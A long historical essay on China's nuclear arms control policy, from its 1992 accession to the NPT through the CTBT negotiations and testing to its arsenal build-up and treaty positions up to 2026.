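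The Soviet collapse may have given China another reason to complete its accession to the NPT. Soviet nuclear weapons remained in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and Kazakhstan borders China. Other governments wanted all three to join the treaty without nuclear weapons, and China could hardly have asked the same of its new neighbour while refusing to join. There is no direct evidence that Chinese leaders reasoned this way.

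The end of the Cold War also made China less useful to Washington as a counterweight to Moscow. Zhan connects China's accession with its rising international status in these years, and treats arms control as an area in which China could deal with the other major powers. This account fits the later 1990s better than the summer of 1991, when China was still trying to recover the standing it had lost in 1989.

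The evidence that Iraq's nuclear programme changed Chinese thinking is thin. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the NPT, had been secretly enriching uranium. The discovery alarmed Western governments and increased the pressure on all nuclear exporters. When his interviewer asked whether Iraq had weakened his trust in the treaty, Sha answered, "Since I don't have that memory, it means it was not that important." But he then talked about Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor, so he may have misunderstood the question. He also misdated China's accession to 1993 and its entry into the IAEA to 1980. His interview is a better source for Chinese officials' arguments than for the order of events.

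China's exports are better evidence of how the discoveries in Iraq affected its government. In October 1991, only months after those discoveries, China agreed to supply Iran with a small calutron, a machine that separates isotopes with magnets. Iraq had used much larger ones to enrich uranium for its bomb programme. Iran belonged to the NPT and could lawfully buy such equipment under safeguards, but a government badly shaken by the Iraqi case would probably have refused to sell it. The case seems to have influenced China chiefly by leading other governments to press it harder.

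### The accession statement

China attached a five-point statement to its instrument of accession, and the American government printed a translation in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The statement did not exclude or change the effect of any provision for China, so it was not a reservation in treaty law, although Sha called it a statement of reservations. A Foreign Ministry spokesman had promised in August that China would attach no conditions, and China accepted the treaty as it stood.

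In the first point, China gave its old aim, the complete prohibition and thorough destruction of nuclear weapons, as its reason for joining. It also said it had considered the "aspirations and demands" of the many countries without nuclear weapons, which it had claimed in 1968 to be defending against the treaty. The second point repeated Zhao Ziyang's 1984 White House toast almost word for word.

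The third point dealt with the inequality China had always complained about, though the words "monopoly" and "discriminatory" no longer appeared. China argued that non-proliferation was "not an end in itself" and would work best if nuclear disarmament made substantial progress. The countries with the largest arsenals should stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and drastically reduce those they had. Their progress would "create conditions" for a world conference on nuclear disarmament. In 1963 and 1964 China had wanted such a conference to begin the process, but now it would meet only after the United States and Russia had acted. Until then, China would not have to negotiate about its own weapons.

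The fourth point listed five further measures:

- The nuclear-weapon states would promise in a treaty never to use nuclear weapons first.
- They would make a binding promise not to use or threaten to use them against countries or zones without nuclear weapons.
- They would support nuclear-weapon-free zones.
- Countries with nuclear weapons abroad would bring them home.
- The major space powers would stop their arms race in outer space.

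These measures would have required little change from China, which had made the first two promises on its own in 1964 and kept no nuclear weapons abroad. The United States would have had to give up far more, including its nuclear weapons in Europe and its threat to use nuclear weapons first in defence of its allies. China had proposed a similar list in 1963 as an alternative to the test ban treaty. In 1992 it presented the list as a way to improve the NPT, but did not make its membership conditional on other states accepting the proposals.

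The last point, China's rejection of Taipei's membership, had little practical effect. Taipei said it would continue to observe the treaty, and the American government still regarded Taipei as bound by it.

France had protected its arsenal in much the same way. It joined the NPT while repeating the conditions Mitterrand had set in 1983 for taking part in disarmament talks. One was that the two superpowers first narrow the gap between their nuclear forces and everyone else's. Neither France nor China expected to have to cut its own arsenal soon.

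### What joining cost

The NPT did not restrict China's own weapons programme. In May 1992, ten weeks after acceding, China held a very large underground nuclear test without breaching the treaty.

Joining the treaty mainly restricted China's nuclear exports. China had said since 1983 that it sold nuclear goods only under safeguards, but it could interpret that policy as it liked, as it had over Algeria. From March 1992 the rule was a legal obligation to every other member. China could also no longer lawfully help Pakistan build nuclear weapons, but it had already given its most damaging assistance, since Pakistan had probably developed its first device by about 1989. China was therefore giving up a practice that had already served much of its purpose.

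France gave up more of its export trade than the NPT required. In September 1991 it adopted full-scope safeguards, which meant selling sensitive nuclear goods only to countries that opened all their nuclear plants to the IAEA, not just the plant that would use the goods. This ruled out new French contracts for such goods with India, Pakistan and Israel, except for safety purposes. China did not adopt the rule when it joined the treaty. At the end of 1991 it had agreed to build Pakistan a power reactor under safeguards, although Pakistan kept its weapons plants closed to inspectors.

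Joining the treaty did not immediately make China a trusted nuclear supplier. Cabanel, writing in April 1992, a month after the accession, still thought that sanctions would probably solve "the problems" that North Korea and China posed. The American government wanted China to end all nuclear cooperation with Iran, although the treaty permitted such cooperation as long as Iran was a member in good standing and accepted safeguards. China cancelled the sale of a 20-megawatt research reactor in 1992 and suspended the sale of two power reactors in 1995, but other projects continued. China made these concessions when it particularly wanted better relations with Washington. They are evidence of American influence, but they cannot show whether China was obeying the NPT, because the sales would have been legal.

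### The ring magnets

Pakistan provided a better test. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 ring magnets to the laboratory that ran Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, which was not under safeguards. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, and ring magnets are used in the top bearing, which holds the spinning tube steady with almost no friction. The order was reportedly worth only about $70,000.

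American newspapers revealed the sale in February 1996. If the Chinese company made the magnets especially for centrifuges, the sale broke the export rule in Article III of the NPT. It probably broke Article I as well, because Pakistan was using the Kahuta plant to make bombs. The treaty does not list the equipment it covers, and China did not yet belong to the Zangger Committee, a group of exporters that keeps such a list. China could therefore dispute whether the treaty covered the magnets, but it is hard to see what peaceful use Kahuta could have had for them.

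In May the American government decided against sanctions, saying that it had no evidence that China's leaders had known about the sale. This conclusion was convenient, since sanctions would also have hurt American companies that wanted to sell to China, but it is plausible. Chinese nuclear companies had made their own deals throughout the 1980s, and a government that wanted to arm Pakistan would hardly have risked a crisis with Washington for a $70,000 sale. Even if the leaders did not know, China was responsible for what its state company exported, and four years after joining the treaty it still lacked the controls to meet its obligations reliably.

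On 11 May 1996 China publicly promised not to assist unsafeguarded nuclear facilities and agreed to improve its export controls. The promise was broader than the NPT's export rule, because "assistance" could include technical advice and ordinary goods that the treaty did not clearly cover. It also ended the argument over whether a ring magnet counted as specially designed. China had joined the treaty largely for political reasons, and it spelled out what membership meant for its companies only under pressure from a scandal and the threat of sanctions.

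### The 1995 conference

By then China had helped to make the NPT permanent. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide by majority vote whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995. China had a vote because it had joined three years earlier. France was probably thinking of this conference when it considered waiting until 1994.

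The United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted to extend the treaty indefinitely. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, preferred a 25-year extension so that they could keep pressing the nuclear powers to disarm. China had ties to both groups. Sha described China as "sandwiched" between them and as "the only potential dissident" among the five nuclear-weapon states.

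According to Sha, China nearly dissented. He had worked with American diplomats for almost three years towards an indefinite extension and assumed that his government agreed. When he reached New York as the working head of the Chinese delegation, he learned that opponents of an indefinite extension had prevailed in Beijing and that he was to support an extension of at most 25 years. They had argued that an indefinite extension would let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons forever, and that rich countries had not given developing ones the help with nuclear energy that the treaty promised. China had made similar arguments against the NPT before joining it.

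Sha says he used three arguments to persuade his government to reverse its position. Many sponsors of indefinite extension were small developing countries with good relations with Beijing, and opposing them would be "politically wrong". A fixed term might also encourage some governments to spend 25 years preparing to build a bomb, which would give the existing nuclear powers less reason to disarm. Finally, more than half of the 178 members had already sponsored the proposal, so it would pass whatever China did.

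Sha first told this story 21 years later, and he gives himself the central role. He also gets dates wrong, so the details may be unreliable. But it would be odd for a Chinese diplomat to invent a story that makes his government look divided and ready to abandon a position he had been defending abroad. If the story is broadly true, objections to the treaty's inequality were still strong in Beijing three years after China joined. The winning argument was partly about proliferation, which Chinese officials had long treated as a secondary danger, and partly about protecting China's reputation among developing countries and not being alone on the losing side.

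China continued to press some of its old demands. At the NPT Review and Extension Conference, it circulated its national statement on security assurances, the promises nuclear powers make to countries without nuclear weapons, through the *Letter dated 25 April 1995 from the Permanent Representative* (1995). But China now also had to answer complaints it had once made about others. The conference's president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, told Sha that China should set an example by disarming first. Sha replied that the superpowers should go first and that China, France and Britain would follow.

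The conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. Sha had told Ali Alatas, the foreign minister of Indonesia, which led the Non-Aligned Movement, that the movement could no longer prevent this but could ask for something in exchange. The non-nuclear states obtained a set of disarmament goals, the first of which was completing by 1996 a treaty banning all nuclear tests. China, which was still testing, accepted that deadline.

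## 1993 to 1996: why China accepted an end to nuclear tests

When China joined the NPT in 1992, it accepted some limits on its nuclear exports but none on improving its own weapons. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, describe the CTBT, by contrast, as the first multilateral treaty in which China agreed to cap its own weapons capabilities under verification. The treaty would also end testing by the five nuclear powers when their programs were at very different stages.

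### What China stood to lose

Sha Zukang became China's chief negotiator on the test ban in the spring of 1995. The totals in the table come from *US can untie the nuclear knot* (Sha 2014), except for the Soviet figure, which is the commonly cited count.

| Country | Nuclear tests | Last test before the CTBT opened for signature |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,032 | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | October 1990 |
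| France | 210 | January 1996 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | November 1991 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 |

Britain had conducted as few tests as China, but it used the American test site in Nevada and shared weapons information with the United States. China had lacked such a partner since the Soviet advisers left in 1960.

A country can build a crude bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. Tests matter more for thermonuclear warheads, in which a small fission bomb sets off a much larger fusion reaction. Designers use tests to find out whether a new warhead works and to make it small and light enough for a better missile. They use much smaller explosions to learn how radiation damages equipment, or whether a warhead would stay safe if an accident set off its conventional explosive at a single point. Computer models can replace some of this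 work, but designers check the models against past test results, so a ban favours the country with the most results.

Chinese weapons scientists complained about this inequality to American visitors in June 1993. NRDC's *The Comprehensive Test Ban* records talks in Beijing between about 25 Chinese experts and a delegation from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. One of the Chinese experts, Chen Xueyin, argued that a ban would only freeze the existing situation and so preserve the leaders' advantage. Even after the reductions planned for 2003, American and Russian arsenals would be about ten times the size of the British, French and Chinese ones. Chen repeated the saying about magistrates and lamps that the People's Daily had used against the NPT in 1968. Another participant, Li Bin, said that the United States had tested so often that it should stop first.

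The gap in knowledge was probably smaller than one would expect from the number of tests each country had conducted. Robert Norris, one of the American visitors, proposed that China had tested so little because it built so few types of warhead. Hu Side, deputy head of the academy that ran the Chinese weapons programme, agreed. Many American tests were for kinds of weapon that China never tried to build. But China was also less able to do without testing. When a Chinese participant asked whether the United States could now rely on simulation, the Americans answered that simulation should be enough to maintain existing warheads, but that American experts still disagreed about how far it could help to design new ones.

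Chen thought a no-first-use pledge by all nuclear powers was more urgent than a test ban. The Americans replied that no country supporting the ban was delaying it for the sake of other measures, and asked whether states without nuclear weapons would really prefer the tests to continue. Chen answered only that those states worried more about nuclear war.

Even so, the Chinese scientists said China might stop testing as early as September 1996 if the other powers promised not to use nuclear weapons first. They were working on explosives less likely to go off in an accident and needed "not very many, only a few" more tests, but were unsure they could finish by 1996. They were speaking informally, but most of their arguments soon reappeared as official Chinese demands.

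China held its 39th nuclear test on 5 October 1993. The same day, it promised to work with other countries to conclude a test ban treaty "no later than 1996", according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report by the Chinese negotiator Zou Yunhua.

### Bargaining in Geneva

By September 1994, eight months into the talks, the negotiators had a 95-page draft with more than a thousand pairs of brackets around disputed words. China also took part in private weekly meetings of the five nuclear powers, although in 1963 its ambassador in Warsaw had protested that a few powers were settling questions of human destiny among themselves. Sha recalled in his Wilson Center interview that the five took turns in the chair.

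All five nuclear powers wanted to protect their own weapons programmes. China proposed banning any weapon test that released nuclear energy, while the other four hoped to continue very small explosions. According to *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), a report by the British disarmament group Acronym, the United States wanted to allow explosions equal to 1.8 kilograms of TNT, Britain 40 to 50 kilograms, Russia at least 10 tons and France 100 to 300 tons. China's strict position was partly tactical, because its officials believed that only the Americans had the equipment to learn much from explosions of a few kilograms. If there had to be a limit, they reportedly wanted one of several hundred tons.

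France and the United States gave up the idea of a treaty that allowed small tests in August 1995. France had announced a new series of tests in the Pacific, which caused anger worldwide, and a panel of experts had told the American government that small tests would do little to keep its weapons safe. French testing did more than Chinese diplomacy to bring about the strict ban that China had formally requested, though China might have preferred a looser one.

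**Peaceful explosions.** China wanted the treaty to permit nuclear explosions for mining, construction and research. Acronym's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) quotes the Chinese delegation's argument that a populous developing country, short of energy and minerals, "cannot abandon forever any promising and potentially useful technology". China offered to accept strict approval procedures and international monitors on site. The United States had abandoned its programme of peaceful explosions in 1977, and the Soviet Union had conducted more than a hundred amid growing doubts about their safety and cost. China had never conducted any. Nearly every other government opposed the exception, mainly because nobody could ensure that a civilian explosion produced no military data.

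Many negotiators suspected that China was stalling. If the talks ran past 1996, American voters might elect a Republican president who opposed the treaty, and the United States would take the blame for its failure. We know of this suspicion largely from Rebecca Johnson, Acronym's correspondent in Geneva. She had previously coordinated Greenpeace's campaign for a test ban (Johnson 2009, *Unfinished Business*), so she was not a neutral observer. But Gill and Medeiros also think it likely that China used the demand to gain time for its tests.

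In June 1996, China dropped its demand that the treaty allow peaceful nuclear explosions. In return, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it got a clause requiring a conference held every ten years to consider allowing them if any member asks. Any member can block an amendment to the treaty by voting against it, so the clause lets China raise the subject again but doesn't give it the right to carry out such explosions.

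China asked for a paragraph in the treaty's preamble urging agreements on no first use of nuclear weapons, and for a separate article giving security assurances to countries without them. The other four nuclear powers refused. Many other governments liked the idea but thought it did not belong in a test ban. China also withdrew its usual call for the complete prohibition and thorough destruction of nuclear weapons, and in September 1995 it accepted milder language from that year's NPT conference. China stopped testing without a no-first-use pledge from the other powers, which the scientists in Beijing had made their condition for stopping.

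The United States and Russia wanted members to be able to request an inspection using evidence from their own satellites and sensors, as well as from the treaty's worldwide network of instruments for detecting explosions. China objected that this would favour the countries with the best equipment, and proposed that the treaty organisation run its own satellites. Acronym called China's position contradictory, because more evidence would clear up false alarms and prevent unnecessary inspections. That is true only if the countries supplying the evidence are honest, and China did not trust the United States to be honest.

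China eventually accepted the use of national intelligence in exchange for a stricter vote on inspections. The 51-member Executive Council would decide whether inspectors could enter a country. The United States had at first wanted a quick initial inspection to go ahead unless the council voted to stop it, and later insisted on approval by a simple majority of 26 votes. China preferred two-thirds, or 34 votes. According to Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), Chinese officials calculated that they needed a threshold of at least 30 to ensure that the United States and its allies could not order an inspection whatever the evidence. The Americans had opposed any further changes to the text, but they agreed to 30 in August 1996 because China might not have signed otherwise.

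China insisted that the treaty should take effect only when all the states able to test had joined, including India, Pakistan and Israel. Britain, Russia, Pakistan and Egypt took a similar position. The final text required 44 named states to ratify before the treaty could take effect. Sha recalled that the negotiators had drawn the list from IAEA data on countries with nuclear capabilities. The requirement met China's demand but ended any prospect of the treaty taking effect early. On 20 June 1996, India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, announced that India would not sign the treaty as it stood.

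The list was useful to China whether or not India joined. If India ratified, it could no longer test a weapon on China's border. If India refused, the treaty would not enter into force, and China had said in 1995 that it would stop testing only once the treaty was in force.

India was now making the argument China used to make. Ghose said that India could not accept limits on its capability while other countries refused to commit to eliminating their weapons, and Indian diplomats told the UN General Assembly that the treaty would perpetuate "a discriminatory status quo". India was especially angry that the other negotiators had reopened the text for China but would not consider India's proposals on disarmament. In the General Assembly vote, China voted in favour, while Tanzania, which had criticised the NPT alongside China in 1968, abstained.

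### Testing through the talks

China conducted six tests during the negotiations: on 10 June and 7 October 1994, 15 May and 17 August 1995, and 8 June and 29 July 1996. Gill and Medeiros calculate that this was more than twice its average pace, and note that China had never before tested twice a year for three years running, or tested in July or August. They think this shows urgency, and they are probably right, although by their own figures China had tested about as often between 1975 and 1978.

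China conducted a nuclear test in May 1995, three days after the end of the NPT conference, which had set 1996 as the deadline for a test ban. Japan suspended its grant aid to China. In August, the month of China's next test, the Japanese parliament passed a resolution of protest and the government froze grants for the rest of the year. People demonstrated outside Chinese embassies in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, and the three governments formally complained about pollution from the test site at Lop Nur. China's president, Jiang Zemin, replied in July 1996 that he understood their concern but that there was no evidence of harm.

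China became more conspicuous as the other nuclear powers stopped testing. In December 1995 it opposed a UN resolution calling for an end to nuclear tests, and after France's last test in January 1996 it was the only country still testing.

It is hard to say how much the protests achieved. Some analysts believed that China cancelled a test planned for the autumn of 1995 to avoid losing more Japanese aid. But China tested three more times after Japan first suspended the grants, and Japan never cut the low-interest loans that made up most of its aid. In late 1996, after China had stopped testing and signed the treaty, the two governments began to negotiate new loans worth about $5.3 billion. The protests did not prevent China from completing its series of tests, but they made it more costly to continue afterward.

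### The contest in Beijing

The Chinese government was split roughly between civilian and military officials. According to Gill and Medeiros, the army and the weapons laboratories did not oppose a test ban in principle but said that China was "not technically ready" for one. They worried that under a ban the United States could maintain its warheads with expensive computers and laboratories that China lacked. They also feared American missile defences, as Chinese specialists had since the 1980s. China might need new warheads to get past such defences, and a ban would prevent it from testing them.

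The Foreign Ministry led the push for signing. Its officials argued that refusing would put China's reputation as a responsible great power at risk and leave it less room for manoeuvre in its diplomacy. They also argued that a treaty might encourage American and Russian disarmament and would help keep the peaceful surroundings China needed for economic growth. Sha was especially active in putting these arguments to military leaders.

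The two camps overlapped somewhat. Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, said in early 1996 that the American demand for a ban on all nuclear explosions was "unreasonable". But Zou Yunhua, an army officer, had written as early as January 1994 that a comprehensive ban was "an inevitable development". She later served on the delegation in Geneva.

In *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, Zou acknowledges that China was not entirely satisfied with the treaty. It had held out longest over the abuse of inspections and the list of states that must ratify, and it accepted the final text as the best one available. She writes that China agreed partly because it put economic development first, as it had long done in setting military spending, and partly because it wanted to keep up with the trend of the modern world. She adds that China already had the force it needed, since it kept nuclear weapons only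 for self-defence and had promised never to use them first. As a serving officer, Zou could hardly have published a claim that her government had weakened the country, but her account agrees with Gill and Medeiros's interviews on the importance of development and China's standing abroad.

China's top leaders sided with the Foreign Ministry over the military, which had recommended that testing continue. Gill and Medeiros suspect that the leaders had accepted a treaty in principle by 1993, since they consistently spoke of finishing it by the end of 1996. The leaders may have expected at first to keep testing until the treaty took effect, or to use the exception for peaceful explosions. Such an early decision would explain why the laboratories rushed their tests while the diplomats negotiated slowly.

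### The last test and the signature

In early June 1996 China announced that it would hold one more test and then stop. It soon withdrew its main objections to the treaty. China held the final test on 29 July, the day negotiations resumed in Geneva after a break. The next day it began a moratorium, a declared halt to testing that it could end at will.

In a statement circulated by its UN ambassador, the Chinese government said that since 1964 it had built "a capable and effective nuclear self-defence force" (Qin, 1996, *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of China*). It called this capability "limited", and did not claim to equal the larger powers or to have no further use for tests. China had tested in 1964 to break a nuclear monopoly, but by 1996 it presented itself as having enough weapons to deter an attack, so that it could stop testing without having caught up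 with the larger powers.

The government told other countries that it was responding to the appeal of the many states without nuclear weapons. At home, it praised the scientists, soldiers and workers who had built the bomb for their "indelible historical feats". Gill and Medeiros think the tribute was meant to reassure the people who had lost the argument in Beijing.

The statement ended with five appeals to other countries, most of them repeated from China's 1992 statement on joining the NPT. The government also called for an end to missile defences that would undermine "strategic security and stability". This appeal had a practical purpose, because such defences were now the most likely reason China might regret ending its nuclear tests.

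When the CTBT opened for signature in New York on 24 September, the United States signed first, as the host country, and China signed second.

### Finished warheads or a real loss

Some observers think China signed because it had finished the warheads it wanted. A commentator wrote in The Japan Times' *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999) that he had assumed at the time that China could foresee a technical breakthrough, though he did not know what kind. Two official reports published in 1999 made this idea more plausible. In one, a committee of the US Congress alleged that China had stolen information about several American warheads, including the W-88, the most advanced. In the other, the Chinese government denied the theft and said that in the 1970s and 1980s its own scientists had mastered the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation, and learned to make small warheads. Gill and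 Medeiros suggest that either stolen information or earlier Chinese progress could have given China's leaders confidence in their arsenal.

Neither report proves much about 1996. Experts still dispute what China stole and how much, and even if it stole a good design, that would not prove that its copy worked. The Chinese government was trying to prove that it had no need to steal. It is also unclear why its scientists wanted so many tests in the 1990s if they really had solved these problems by the 1980s.

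The tests are better evidence. In June 1993 the scientists had asked for a few more tests, and they got seven. The laboratories probably used them to complete their most urgent work, and China dropped its most obstructive demand only when one test remained. The needs of the weapons programme seem to have determined when China stopped testing.

The seven tests do not explain why China agreed to stop testing permanently. The military still wanted more tests in 1996, but the leaders overruled it. China had promised to help finish the treaty in 1996 before it held six of the seven tests, so it could not have known their results. The physicist Sun Xiangli, who worked in the Chinese weapons complex, compared the five nuclear powers' programmes in *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy* (1997) and concluded that the ban constrained China's the most. Sun had some reason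 to stress the sacrifice, because the paper also called for American and Russian concessions, but the other powers' test totals and computing resources support the conclusion.

The ban mostly limited China's future weapons. Richard Garwin, an American physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, told the Chinese in 1993 that engineers find faults in old warheads by taking them apart and testing the pieces, and that a country with a small arsenal can cheaply rebuild the same design. Zou also wrote that China would keep its weapons safe and reliable without testing. The ban limited the other nuclear powers too. In January 1996 John Holum, the head of the American arms control agency, told the Geneva conference that without tests no country could confidently develop very small nuclear weapons or an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. The United States had studied such lasers for missile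 defence, so the ban gave China some protection. But China still had less test data than the United States to help it improve its warheads in other ways.

China probably did not sign just because India was likely to keep the treaty from taking effect, which would have made signing less risky. China announced its final test in early June, about two weeks before India said it would not sign. Its moratorium also went further than its 1995 position, which would have let it test until the treaty entered into force. China then signed even though India's refusal gave it an excuse to hold back.

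Refusing to sign would have hurt China mainly politically. It would have been the only one of the five nuclear powers to reject a treaty that most developing countries supported and that it had promised to help finish. Gill and Medeiros consider this the main reason China signed, and they stress that the Foreign Ministry appealed to national interest rather than to a belief in international cooperation for its own sake. That fits the bargaining in Geneva, where China gave way on no first use, its oldest principle, but would not sign until any inspection sought by the United States needed 30 votes to go ahead.

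## 1996 to 2026: which limits China has kept, and which it refuses

China signed the CTBT in September 1996, having already declared a moratorium on its own tests. A later government could have abandoned either commitment, but thirty years later China says it has kept both. It has accepted very few other limits on its own forces since 1996, and its arsenal has more than doubled since 2019.

### Commitments that have lasted

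China remains a member of the NPT and now defends the treaty it once called a conspiracy. On 8 October 2026, Sun Xiaobo, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, reaffirmed China's support for it at a UN committee, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). China also invokes the treaty against the American and British plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) objects that the submarines' reactors would carry weapons-grade uranium to a country without nuclear weapons.

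The NPT's members hold a review conference about every five years. The 2026 conference ended without an agreed document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). In papers submitted during the preparations in July 2024, China had asked the nuclear-weapon states for a treaty, or at least a political statement, on mutual no first use, and for a binding promise not to threaten countries without nuclear weapons. It had made both requests in its 1992 accession statement. At the conference, a group of non-governmental organisations named China and the United States among the states delaying the test ban, in the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026).

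China tightened its export rules after the ring-magnet scandal. In 1997 it issued regulations on nuclear exports, joined the Zangger Committee and promised the United States that it would start no new nuclear projects in Iran. The two governments brought their 1985 cooperation agreement into effect in 1998. In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to require full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. China had not adopted that rule when it joined the NPT, and it has made an exception for Pakistan. Around 2010 it agreed to build two more power reactors there, arguing that a pre-2004 agreement covered them. American officials disputed this, but they had weakened their case in 2008 by persuading the group to exempt India.

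China says its moratorium on nuclear testing reached 30 years in July 2026. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026), a commentary on the anniversary, presents the moratorium as evidence that Chinese policy is stable and predictable. China has also set up stations for the CTBT's monitoring network, six of which had been certified by August 2025. The white paper says China conducted fewer tests than any other nuclear-weapon state, to avoid provoking an arms race. But Sha Zukang counted 45 tests each for China and Britain, and the Chinese military wanted to continue testing in 1996.

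China still repeats its unconditional 1964 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Nobody can verify such a pledge, and changes in China's nuclear force have made it harder to interpret. According to the US Defense Department, China has begun to build a launch-on-warning capability, which would let it fire its missiles after sensors detect an incoming attack but before the first warhead lands. Such a launch would be consistent with the pledge if the warning was correct, but if China launched on a false alarm, it would have used nuclear weapons first without intending to.

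### Treaties it has not accepted

China says it supports the CTBT's early entry into force, but it has not ratified the treaty. The US Senate rejected ratification in October 1999, which gave Chinese officials an obvious reason to wait. Sha titled a 2014 article *US can untie the nuclear knot*.

If China alone ratified the CTBT, its legal obligations would barely change. The treaty would still lack eight of the ratifications it needs to enter into force, and signatories already have a duty not to defeat its purpose. In September 2016 the five nuclear-weapon states said publicly that any nuclear test explosion would defeat that purpose. China probably holds back for political reasons, since ratifying first would give up a bargaining position and make it more awkward to resume testing if the United States did.

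China has also not joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, although the ban resembles what Zhou Enlai proposed to the world's governments in 1963. China abstained when the UN General Assembly voted in 2016 to open negotiations, and did not take part in them. The other four nuclear-weapon states voted against. The white paper still calls for a legal instrument on complete prohibition and thorough destruction, but wants all the nuclear-weapon states to conclude it. No nuclear-armed country has joined the 2017 treaty, so China would be disarming alone if it joined.

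A proposed ban on producing uranium and plutonium for weapons would affect China sooner. China supports negotiating one, but only at the Conference on Disarmament, where any member can block progress. The other four nuclear-weapon states have announced that they no longer produce such material, but China has not, so it remains free to enlarge its stockpile.

Washington cares most about China's refusal to accept numerical limits. The white paper says that the countries with the largest arsenals must first make "drastic and substantive reductions", and that the others should then join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". It does not say how deep the reductions must be. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing its central limits, and his government called for a new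 kind of arms control that would include China, as the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts.

Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. Hui Zhang, a nuclear policy researcher at Harvard, had argued the day before that they could not negotiate warhead numbers in one day but could agree on principles and tell their experts to begin (Zhang (2026), in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*). The leaders agreed on less than he had proposed. In their joint statement, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set out no steps towards limits.

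China showed one possible sign of movement. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi again called for complete prohibition but did not repeat the demand for deep American and Russian cuts first. Xi may only have been avoiding an argument with his guests. That morning Trump had told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. If Trump reported this accurately, China has kept its condition and specified a number, at least in conversation.

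Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, proposed after the summit that all five nuclear-weapon states freeze the size of their nuclear forces. A freeze would stop China's expansion, but it would leave China with about 620 warheads against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. In Beijing in 1993, Chen Xueyin made the same objection to the test ban.

### From 290 warheads to 620

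In 2019 China had about 290 warheads and could have reached the American mainland with only a minority of them, according to *China’s Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). It now has an estimated 620, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) calls its arsenal the fastest growing in the world. Since 2020 China has built about 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields. *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* (Rust, 2025) reports that at a parade in September 2025 China officially confirmed for the first time that it could deliver nuclear weapons from land, sea and air. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030.

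Some American officials expect much more. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in early 2026 that China might reach parity within four or five years, according to Newsday. That is hard to square with the Pentagon's forecast. Even 1,000 warheads would be about a fifth of the American total, and fewer than the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed each side. Zhang considers parity impossible for China. Yeaw's complaint that China had not disclosed how large a force it wants was better supported.

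Many in Washington call the build-up a "strategic breakout" and suspect that China wants to coerce its neighbours or to be able to fight a limited nuclear war. Zhang, who draws on little-used Chinese sources, thinks that China has kept its old strategy but changed its main adversary. By this account, Chinese leaders shaped the force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union. They judged it sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and then stopped building. That force could hardly have retaliated against the United States, but China had close relations with Washington at the time and did not need it to.

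After 2011 China came to see the United States as its main adversary, and its leaders decided how large the new force would be during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. They feared that American weapons could destroy most of China's missiles on the ground and that missile defences could stop the rest. More missiles, in more places, would make both tasks harder. Golden Dome, a planned American defence system with interceptors in space, has since given them more reason to worry.

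Zhang's explanation accounts for the timing better than missile defence alone would. Chinese specialists had worried about American defences since the 1980s, and in 2002 the United States left the treaty that restricted them, yet the arsenal grew slowly until about 2019. But a force that can survive an American attack can also support threats against a neighbour, and observers cannot tell from the silos which purpose Chinese leaders had in mind. The wish for a secure deterrent also does not explain why they would need 1,000 warheads rather than 500.

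Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, puts more weight on politics. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), he writes that Chinese officials increasingly insist on stabilising political relations with Washington before taking on nuclear issues. China's conduct supports this. The two governments met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. If China feared only for the survival of its missiles, it would have had good reason to keep talking about the weapons that threaten them.

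The build-up also helps answer an older question, whether China signed the CTBT because it had finished the warheads it wanted. Zhang writes that the new force uses designs China completed before it stopped testing in 1996. The test ban therefore did not prevent a large increase in the number of warheads, but it may have limited their quality. Wu (2025) writes in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* that the ban kept the Chinese programme at a low technical level, especially in the reliability of its warheads and the design of new ones.

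### The dispute over secret tests

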